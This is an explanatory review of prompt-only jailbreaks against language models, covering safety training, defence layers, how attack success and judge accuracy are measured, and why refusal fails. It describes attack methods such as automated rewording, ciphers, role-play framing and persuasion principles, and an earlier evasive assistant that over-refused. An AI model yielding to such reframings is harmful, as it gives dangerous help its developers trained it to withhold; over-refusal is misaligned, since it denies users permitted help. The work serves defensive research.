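# Defending language models against jailbreaks that need only a few prompts, and what such jailbreaks show about safety training

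## What are prompt-only jailbreaks and safety training?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers train their models to answer ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones, such as requests for help writing malware. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks require a copy of the model and a lot of computing power, but others require only a chat box, where the attacker sends a request, reads the reply, rewords the request and tries again. Researchers call an attack that works through text alone a prompt-only or black-box attack, and call each prompt sent to the model a query.

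*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The model returns a reply R. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful help, finds that R fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares R with P rather than T(P), because the transformation may hide what the attacker wants. The definition also assumes that the model would refuse P if asked directly. A model without safety training wouldn't refuse, so an attacker has no need to jailbreak it.

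### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which has many abilities, including some its developers don't want it to have. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on far less data. Safety training is the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

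*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three steps that became the usual method. The OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors to help turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which reply a contractor would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Contractors preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

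The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each reply y to a prompt x. Leaving aside some terms that protect the model's other abilities, the last step of training maximises the average score over the prompts in the training set. The score predicts what certain people would like, mostly the contractors and the researchers, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. It does not measure harm directly. A refusal gets a high score only so far as those people preferred refusals when they saw similar requests.

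The average also covers only the prompts in the training set. For InstructGPT that meant about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most came from OpenAI's customers, most were in English, and nearly half of those in the ranking set asked the model to generate text. The model's behaviour on any other prompt depends on how the training generalises. It can generalise a long way. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data held very few of either. Much of the research on jailbreaks is about whether refusal generalises as far as instruction-following does.

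InstructGPT was mainly about following instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic targeted harmful replies more directly, and replaced human labels for harm with an AI's. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, and gave it harmful prompts, which it tended to answer. They asked it to criticise its answer in light of a written principle and rewrite it, and repeated this with other principles drawn at random from a list of about ten. They used the rewritten answers as the supervised examples. In the second stage, the newly trained model produced pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a model chose the better reply in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as before.

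The harmful prompts came from red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Crowdworkers had chatted with earlier models and tried to provoke harmful responses. The method therefore used no human labels for harm, but the range of harmful requests in its training prompts still depended on what the crowdworkers had thought to try.

Rewarding refusal can make a model refuse too much. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers had rated evasive replies highly, and the resulting assistant often declined to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called a false refusal. The need to avoid false refusals limits how strict any defence against jailbreaks can be, since a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

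Developers have since added to the method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, the company uses reinforcement learning to train its current models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps them apply specific written policies. The training data now also includes attacks that other models wrote. These attacks make the range of training prompts much wider, but it still doesn't cover every possible prompt, so OpenAI tests the model with attackers that had no part in producing the training data.

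### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's output, and use this to search for a prompt that works. Anyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are public. Some services give less access than this but more than the text alone, because they also return the probability of each token. From those probabilities, an attacker can tell that a change to the prompt has made compliance more likely, even while the model still refuses.

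*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a defence, describes a prompt-only attacker who can submit any text and see the system's final output, but not its weights, its internal signals or the defence's intermediate results. The attacker can still learn from a refusal, adjust the prompt and try again, or practise on a different model first. Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully protect it from white-box methods. NIST notes that attack strings computed on a model with public weights have also worked against closed models.

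A second distinction concerns what the attacker changes. A token-level attack adds a computed, usually unreadable string of characters to the request. A meaning-level attack stays in readable language and changes how the request is framed, such as by placing it in a role or a story. (The literature mostly calls these "prompt-level" attacks, a term that also covers encoded text.) Token-level attacks came out of mathematical optimisation and usually need either the weights or a great many queries. Meaning-level attacks are closer to social engineering, which manipulates people into giving up what they should protect. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) showed that automated rewording could succeed on several commercial models after twenty to thirty queries on average. The token-level method they compared it with used about 256,000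 queries on models with public weights.

Most published attacks now work through prompts alone. This is true of 23 of the 34 that Xu and colleagues tabulate, and all 23 require only the ability to send text and read replies.

The number of queries matters to a defender first because attacks that need fewer queries take less time and money. Chao and colleagues reported that a successful attack on Vicuna, an open model, took 34 seconds and cost less than three US cents on average. Skill matters too, since an attack in plain language requires no specialist hardware or mathematics, and people can share it by copying it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks on which a technique that works on the first or second try rates as more severe than one that takes skilled prompting and many retries. In its fuller account of the scale, Anthropic scores this ease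 of use separately from how dangerous the unlocked help is, and adds points for a technique that is easy to find.

Jailbreaks that need only a few prompts are also harder to block or detect. NIST's list of defences includes query limits and monitoring of user activity, both of which work best against attacks that send many queries. A quarter of a million variations on one request would exceed any reasonable limit and stand out in any log, while twenty look much like a person having trouble getting an answer.

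One harmful reply is not always enough to do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals or a ban would hinder them even after they had obtained one answer. The argument is weaker where a single reply does most of the damage. It also assumes that the attacker must find a new jailbreak for each step, which is false if they have a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

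### Where a defence can act

Surveys divide the defences slightly differently. Xu and colleagues count five stages, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has six. Neither scheme includes the user's past behaviour, which providers now rely on a good deal. These differences matter little if one follows a prompt through a provider's system.

Some defences filter or alter the prompt before the model acts on it. A filter may use hand-written rules, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a stretch of text is), or a safeguard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts, replies or whole exchanges as allowed or blocked. Other defences paraphrase the prompt or add a reminder of the safety rules. Such a check need not delay the answer much. In Yin and colleagues' design, the system sends the prompt to the model and the defence at the same time and holds back the model's output until the defence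 finishes, so the user waits for the slower of the two, plus a little overhead.

Developers can also defend a model through its training. This includes ordinary safety training and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, ideally new ones found during training, so that it learns to refuse them. Xu and colleagues found fine-tuning to be one of the most common families of defence. It adds little overhead once the model is running, but the developer has to repeat the work for every new model. NIST also lists two measures that aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, rather than train it to refuse. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. If either worked fully, a jailbroken model would have no dangerous knowledge to reveal. NIST is cautious about both because filtering may leave a model worse at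 recognising harmful content, and attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned material.

Some defences work while the model is generating its answer. A reasoning model may consider the developer's policy in its chain of thought. The software that picks each token can favour safer continuations. A probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, can flag an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI introduced such classifiers with GPT-5.6, for two of the family's three models, and they can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

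After the model replies, a safeguard classifier can evaluate the prompt and reply together and block the pair, or a second model can revise the reply. An output check is attractive because it examines any harmful content directly, whatever prompt wording produced it.

The last place is the account's history. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic analyses misuse after it happens and controls who gets access, and NIST mentions identity checks and bans. An account's history can also affect how the model responds. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it has trained the model to refuse more readily when the user is flagged as high-risk.

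Large providers combine several layers of defense. OpenAI describes its approach as trained refusals, then classifiers around the model, then offline detection, and Anthropic says that none of its own safeguards is perfect alone. Combining layers helps less when they fail on the same prompts. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent. NIST warns that classifiers may fail together with the models they monitor. In the worst case, the second layer catches nothing that the first missed, and the two together still miss one attack in ten.

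Jailbreak results also depend on which layers of defense a test includes. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra are for the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in use, so they measure how well the safety training resists jailbreaks. A real user would also have to get past the classifiers.

### How jailbreaks differ from prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, while indirect prompt injection is an attack by a third party, often against the user. The third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat text it was only meant to read as a command.

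Jailbreaks and prompt injection can overlap when a user tries to override the instructions that an application's designer has given the model. NIST and OpenAI both call this direct prompt injection. It can be a step in a jailbreak, or it can have another purpose, such as extracting the designer's hidden instructions. OpenAI tests it separately from jailbreaks.

The distinction matters because a good defence against planted instructions may be useless against a user. One common method marks off the untrusted text and tells the model to treat everything inside the marks as data. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a direct jailbreak has no separate untrusted section, since the user's whole message is the attack. A system can still mark the entire message as data, but two related methods had nothing to act on and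 gave no protection in the paper's tests. Scores for resisting planted instructions also don't measure resistance to direct jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts with GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't measure how often a user could succeed by rewording a request.

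## How is the success of an attack or a defence measured?

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it gets a harmful answer within a stated number of tries, k. Researchers run the attack on a list of harmful requests, and a judge labels each reply 1 if it gives harmful help and 0 otherwise. A request counts as a success if any of its replies, up to k, gets a 1. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests that eventually get a harmful answer, not tries that succeed. If k is 50, an attacker who fails 49 times and succeeds on the fiftieth try has a success rate of 100% on that request.

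### Why the number of tries matters

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten tries, 64% in fifty, and 98% in two hundred. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures for the same attack on the same model.

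Researchers have sometimes compared the success rates of attacks that had very different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper in which a new attack scored 89% and GCG, a well-known token-level attack, scored 31%. The new attack could succeed on any of 392 replies per request, while GCG had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

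They also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. With fifty replies per request and the model's randomness turned up, the judge counted at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, also with about fifty tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone could account for much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

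The formula assumes that tries are independent, and often they aren't. If a model runs without randomness, the same prompt always gets the same reply, so repeating it adds nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal should have a higher p on later tries. If the provider bans the account after a few suspicious messages, p drops to zero.

The formula also fails when applied to an average over many requests. Suppose half the requests on a list succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 2%, so the formula predicts that fifty tries will succeed on 64% of the list. They succeed on only 43.5%, and no number of tries will get past 50%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in real data from an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of each request. For any single request,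 success rose with the number of tries much as the formula predicts. The average over 159 requests rose far more slowly on most models, because some requests had tiny success probabilities and kept failing for thousands of tries.

If one knows how those probabilities are spread, one can forecast the success rate at a number of tries too expensive to test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the rate at N tries from the rate at a smaller number n:

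rate(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − rate(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests have success probabilities near zero. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests in 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 to within two percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the tested range deserve less trust. Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than a rival attack at one try but better by fifteen.

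### Queries, time and money

Queries per success is the average number of queries an attack needed on the requests where it succeeded. It can mislead because it leaves out failed runs. In tests by Chao and colleagues, the automated rewording attack took 13.7 queries per success on an early Claude model and 23.7 on GPT-4, which makes Claude look easier to break. But the attack worked on 3% of requests to Claude and 48% of requests to GPT-4, and each failed run used all 90 queries it was allowed. With failed runs included, the attack used about 2,900 queries for each success on Claude and about 120 on GPT-4.

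Some teams measure time instead. Anthropic's red-teamers report how many hours they took to find a jailbreak, but that figure depends heavily on who they are and what they already know. Costs in money are easier to compare. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate how much an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. They multiply the price of a query by the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker must test and the average number of queries used on each. They assume the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. They also discount near-duplicates, since ten variants of one trick are less of a weakness than ten separate tricks.

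If no candidate works, the team reports a lower bound on the cost. To calculate it, they assume that a pool of that size would hold three working jailbreaks on average, since such a pool would still contain none about 5% of the time. The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and uses only fixed prompts, without adapting them to the model's replies, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

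### How judges work

The simplest way to measure an attack's success is to search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the reply as a jailbreak if none appear. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but a reply can avoid refusing without giving any help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages for which models have little training text. On three small open models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by matching refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model with a detailed rubric. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

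A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled or ranked. It can recognise a harmful answer that begins with an apology, but it may do badly on replies unlike its training data. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%. For an attack that uses fictional framing, the classifier's figure was 0% and the rubric judge's was 37.3%. This disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong.

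A rubric judge is a general language model with written instructions for scoring. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric from 2024, the judge records whether the reply refuses and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other reply scores (s + c − 2)/8, so a reply with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success. Other rubrics list the content that a harmful answer to each question would contain. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, counts a reply as harmful if it meets at least half as many of the listed criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

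Researchers check the other judges against human labels, though people disagree too, and few can tell whether instructions for a chemical weapon would work. Labellers also need a definition of success. FAR.AI's labellers counted an answer as a success only if it had enough detail for an expert to check. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told theirs to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice.

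### How often judges are wrong

Chao and colleagues made an early comparison of judges for their 2023–24 paper. They checked six automated judges against the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
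| Refusal-word matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard, an open classifier | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT, an older and smaller kind of model | 66% | 4% | 74% |

The researchers chose Llama Guard over GPT-4 for their experiments because it flagged fewer harmless replies and other teams could run it themselves. Llama Guard missed nearly half the jailbreaks in this sample, so the success rates they published may well be too low.

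FAR.AI's check from July 2026 is larger. Its judge combines three graders that run on GPT-5.4 mini. They score how fully a reply complies, whether it answers the attacker's question, and how much of the listed harmful content it contains. A reply must pass all three to be flagged. On 600 replies labelled by FAR.AI's red team, the judge matched the human labels 89.0% of the time, flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

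Those figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy a little. At first, the judge agreed with the human labels on 86% of replies, flagged 2.9% of harmless replies and missed 28.5% of jailbreaks. The team then relabelled only the 84 replies on which the people and the judge disagreed. This corrected some human mistakes, but it couldn't reveal replies on which both were wrong. After the relabelling, the 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks, so the miss rate comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The check therefore doesn't show how often the judge would miss a jailbreak of a well-defended model, which is where its accuracy matters most.

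Results for other judges vary widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave three small open models a one-question rubric and tested them on 596 human-labelled replies. The models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful replies, while a classifier trained for the task missed under 3%. Gao hadn't tuned the rubric, so its wording may explain part of the gap.

That same classifier did little better than chance in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, who collected 6,642 human labels and tested four judges. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the hard cases. The study shows that judges are poor at telling real jailbreaks from convincing imitations, not that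 they are wrong half the time in an ordinary test.

### What judge errors do to a low success rate

Let t be the true success rate with one try per request, h the share of real jailbreaks the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

m = h × t + f × (1 − t)

For FAR.AI's judge, h is 0.764 and f is 0.023. If nobody could jailbreak a model, the measured success rate would still be 2.3%. A true rate of 1% would be measured as 3.0%, and a true rate of 50% as 39%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 9%. The judge makes a model look weaker than it is below that rate and stronger than it is above it.

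The judge's false alarms distort low measured rates the most. At a measured rate of 3%, about three-quarters of the apparent jailbreaks would be false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for f runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so a measured 3% is compatible with a true rate of zero. If two models score 1% and 3%, the difference may therefore be due entirely to the judge's errors, unless people have read the replies the judge marked as successful.

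Repeated tries give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If f is 2.3% and false alarms are independent, a model that gives only harmless replies will appear to fail on 69% of requests when each is tried fifty times. Schwinn and colleagues saw this effect in an attack that tries up to 10,000 altered copies of each request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. False alarms affect FAR.AI's main results much less, because a jailbreak counts as universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, and scattered false alarms won't reach that threshold.

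Gao recommends multiplying the measured attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, as do Schwinn and colleagues. This works only if the precision comes from the same test, because precision depends on how common jailbreaks are among the replies. With FAR.AI's error rates, it would be 97% if half the replies were jailbreaks but 25% if one in a hundred were. The correction also doesn't account for jailbreaks the judge missed.

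A judge may also make different kinds of errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each model correctly. The measured success rate is 60% for the first model, where most of the judge's errors are false alarms, and 46% for the second, where most are missed jailbreaks.

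### Shared benchmarks and comparisons between studies

Three benchmarks from 2024 made results easier to compare. HarmBench has a test set of 400 harmful requests, sorted by topic and type, and a trained classifier to judge the replies. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation. StrongREJECT standardised the scoring of replies and showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but its reply was of little use.

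Two results on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with a different language model from the original, and they warn that the original accuracy checks no longer apply. They also show how much the number of tries allowed matters on a fixed list of requests. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack first scored 64% and a fictional-framing attack 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-framing attack rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

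Most attacks have settings too, such as the number of conversation rounds or the choice of template. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers usually report too few of these settings. They propose publishing the gap between the best and average settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. The second figure is more useful to a defender, who has to guard against every version of an attack.

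A high success rate is weak evidence about a model's safety if the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that had reported success rates above 80% on requests for prohibited political activity. They judged that only one of the study's ten requests in that category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

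Their general rule is that two success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. If more patients survive two years on one drug than survive three years on another, that doesn't show the first drug is better. Most comparisons between the headline figures of separate jailbreak papers fail this standard. Comparisons within one study are safer, if the attacks had equal numbers of tries and the researchers checked the judge's accuracy on each model.

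Claims about universal jailbreaks need the same care, because tests set different thresholds. FAR.AI requires a universal jailbreak to succeed on 75% of 72 requests in a domain. In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

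Some jailbreaks make the model worse at its task, because it may have to decode a disguised request, play a role and disguise its answer while solving a hard problem. Researchers measure this loss by applying the jailbreak to harmless exam questions with known answers. Cunningham and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model lost most of its ability on this test under the second jailbreak.

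Defenders can't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, also from Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five tests, four of them in biology. For each jailbreak they used whichever of ten ways of asking worked best, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as possible, lost 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode disguised text that weaker ones can't.

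Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers. The others, which relied on methods such as role-play, generally lowered the score of every model above Haiku by less than a tenth. The loss of ability therefore offers little protection against meaning-level attacks. The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut its performance by 40% on average. Exam scores are also only an indirect measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon.

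### What a defence costs

A low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence rejects. XSTest measures this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and adds 200 unsafe prompts to check that the model still refuses those. OR-Bench is similar but has about 80,000 prompts, which a language model helped to write. Both use safe prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so a model that refuses 10% of them will refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

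Providers can also measure refusals on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers refused 0.38% of requests, while a newer version, which ran in the background without blocking anything, flagged 0.05%. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the figures overstate false refusals. But false refusals can be much more common than average among biologists and chemists, whose ordinary questions look most like the ones the classifiers are meant to stop.

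Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be before the system blocks a reply. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore requires them to have the same false refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this before their first red-teaming comparison by setting both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

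Computing overhead is the extra computation a defence needs, as a share of what the model uses without it. The earlier Anthropic system added 23% to every request, harmless or not. An intermediate design used about 50% more computation than the earlier system, and the newer system uses about a fortieth as much as the intermediate design. If the 23% figure applies to the same setup, the overhead is now about 1%.

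## Why does safety training fail on reworded requests?

In 2023 and 2024, Chao and colleagues tried their automated rewording attack on seven models. One language model rewrote a harmful request, then revised it again based on the target model's reply. For comparison, they also tested ten popular jailbreaks that people had written and shared online. Success rates varied widely from model to model.

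| Target model | Automated rewording | Shared jailbreaks (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |

The two columns aren't comparable with each other, because only the first allows many tries per request.

The attack didn't need a long search. For each request, the attacking model held up to 30 separate conversations, with at most three rewrites in each. When the researchers allowed longer conversations on Vicuna, the attack succeeded most often on the first or second rewrite within a conversation. (It still took ten queries on average, because many conversations led nowhere.)

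Refusal must have failed across a wide range of ordinary language. A model writing readable prose found a successful wording for nearly half the requests to GPT-4, typically in a few dozen tries. If refusal had failed only on a few strange wordings, the search would have taken much longer. Models from different companies also shared some of these weaknesses. Prompts that had worked on GPT-4 worked unchanged on Vicuna 71% of the time and on Gemini 44%.

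Training also made a large difference. Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2 both started from Llama 2 base models. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on shared ChatGPT conversations, without dedicated safety training, while Meta trained its chat model extensively to refuse. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna and 4% of requests to Llama 2. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the Vicuna model was nearly twice the size. The researchers also ran each model with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and differences between these prompts may account for some of the gap.

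The attack almost never worked on Llama 2 or the Claude models, so the high figures don't show that all safety training is superficial. A low score against one attack doesn't show general resistance either. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, ran a token-level attack on the same version of Llama 2 and got harmful answers to 37% of requests on one list and 66% on another. The table is evidence of how safety training can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens now, because developers have long since replaced all seven models.

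### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations in *Jailbroken* (2023). One is that the goals of training compete. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary conversation, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing it means disobeying an instruction or breaking a pattern that training strongly favours. Safety training teaches the model which goal to put first on the prompts it includes, but on an unfamiliar prompt the tendency to comply may be stronger than the tendency to refuse.

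Wei and colleagues' other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers less than the model can do, so the model may understand a phrasing that resembles none of the refusal examples. They designed attacks based on both explanations, and the attacks succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming of GPT-4 and an early Claude model. That supports their explanations, though an attack can work for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

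If coverage is the problem, models should do worse on whatever their training covered thinly. The table above gives some weak evidence of this. The shared jailbreaks worked 56% of the time on Vicuna and 3% on GPT-4, while the success rate of fresh rewordings fell only from 88% to 48%. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 to refuse the shared jailbreaks because they were already public, but the attacking model hadn't yet written the rewordings.

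Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, provide a more direct test. They retrained three open models from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, using about 7,400 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. Their training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that makes the safe reply in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. They then tested the models on harmful requests from other sources. The models gave harmful replies 29.7% of the time on topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% on better-covered topics.

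But refusal clearly depends on more than coverage in the training data. Requests about child sexual abuse were under 1% of the training prompts, yet the models never gave a harmful reply to one. Prompts that a classifier labelled "other" or not clearly harmful were over 10% of the training set, but the models failed on about half of such prompts in testing. Some kinds of harm are presumably easier to recognise than others. The experiment also varied the topic of the request, while a meaning-level attack keeps the topic and varies the framing.

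Both explanations imply that making a model bigger won't solve the problem, since a more capable model can interpret more phrasings of a request and its training objectives still conflict. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model was much less safe after standard DPO than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They trained each size only once, so this result is only suggestive.

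The two explanations favour different defences. If the problem is coverage, developers can widen the range of training prompts, for instance through adversarial training. They can also add a safeguard as capable as the model, which Wei and colleagues called safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode a disguised request can't block it, even though the model may be able to decode it. If the problem is conflict between goals, more examples will settle some cases but leave the conflict in place. It would make more sense to change how training weighs the goals, or to leave the decision to a separate model not trained to be helpful.

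### Ordinary social pressure

Everyday persuasion may be enough to bring these goals into conflict, without an elaborate disguise. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. All three models write out some reasoning before they answer.

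Each persuasive prompt used one of seven principles, such as authority, liking or scarcity, described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. For each persuasive prompt, the researchers wrote a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt, or 126,000 in all. A language model judged the replies, and the researchers checked its ratings against those of two people.

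Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to something specific to one company's training.

Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because an effect is easiest to detect there. The figures therefore don't show how often these models help people make drugs, and there might be no effect on requests that a model always refuses. The increase in compliance also ranged from 7 to 36 percentage points across the seven principles. Commitment had the largest increase, but it involved an earlier exchange that its control lacked, so the two differed in more than social pressure. Without commitment, the average increase is about 12 points.

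Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% for one persuasion principle to 57% for another, even though every principle's controls covered the same models and substances. Seemingly neutral differences in context changed the models' decisions more than persuasion did on average. This is what one would expect if refusal depends on many features of a prompt that have nothing to do with harm.

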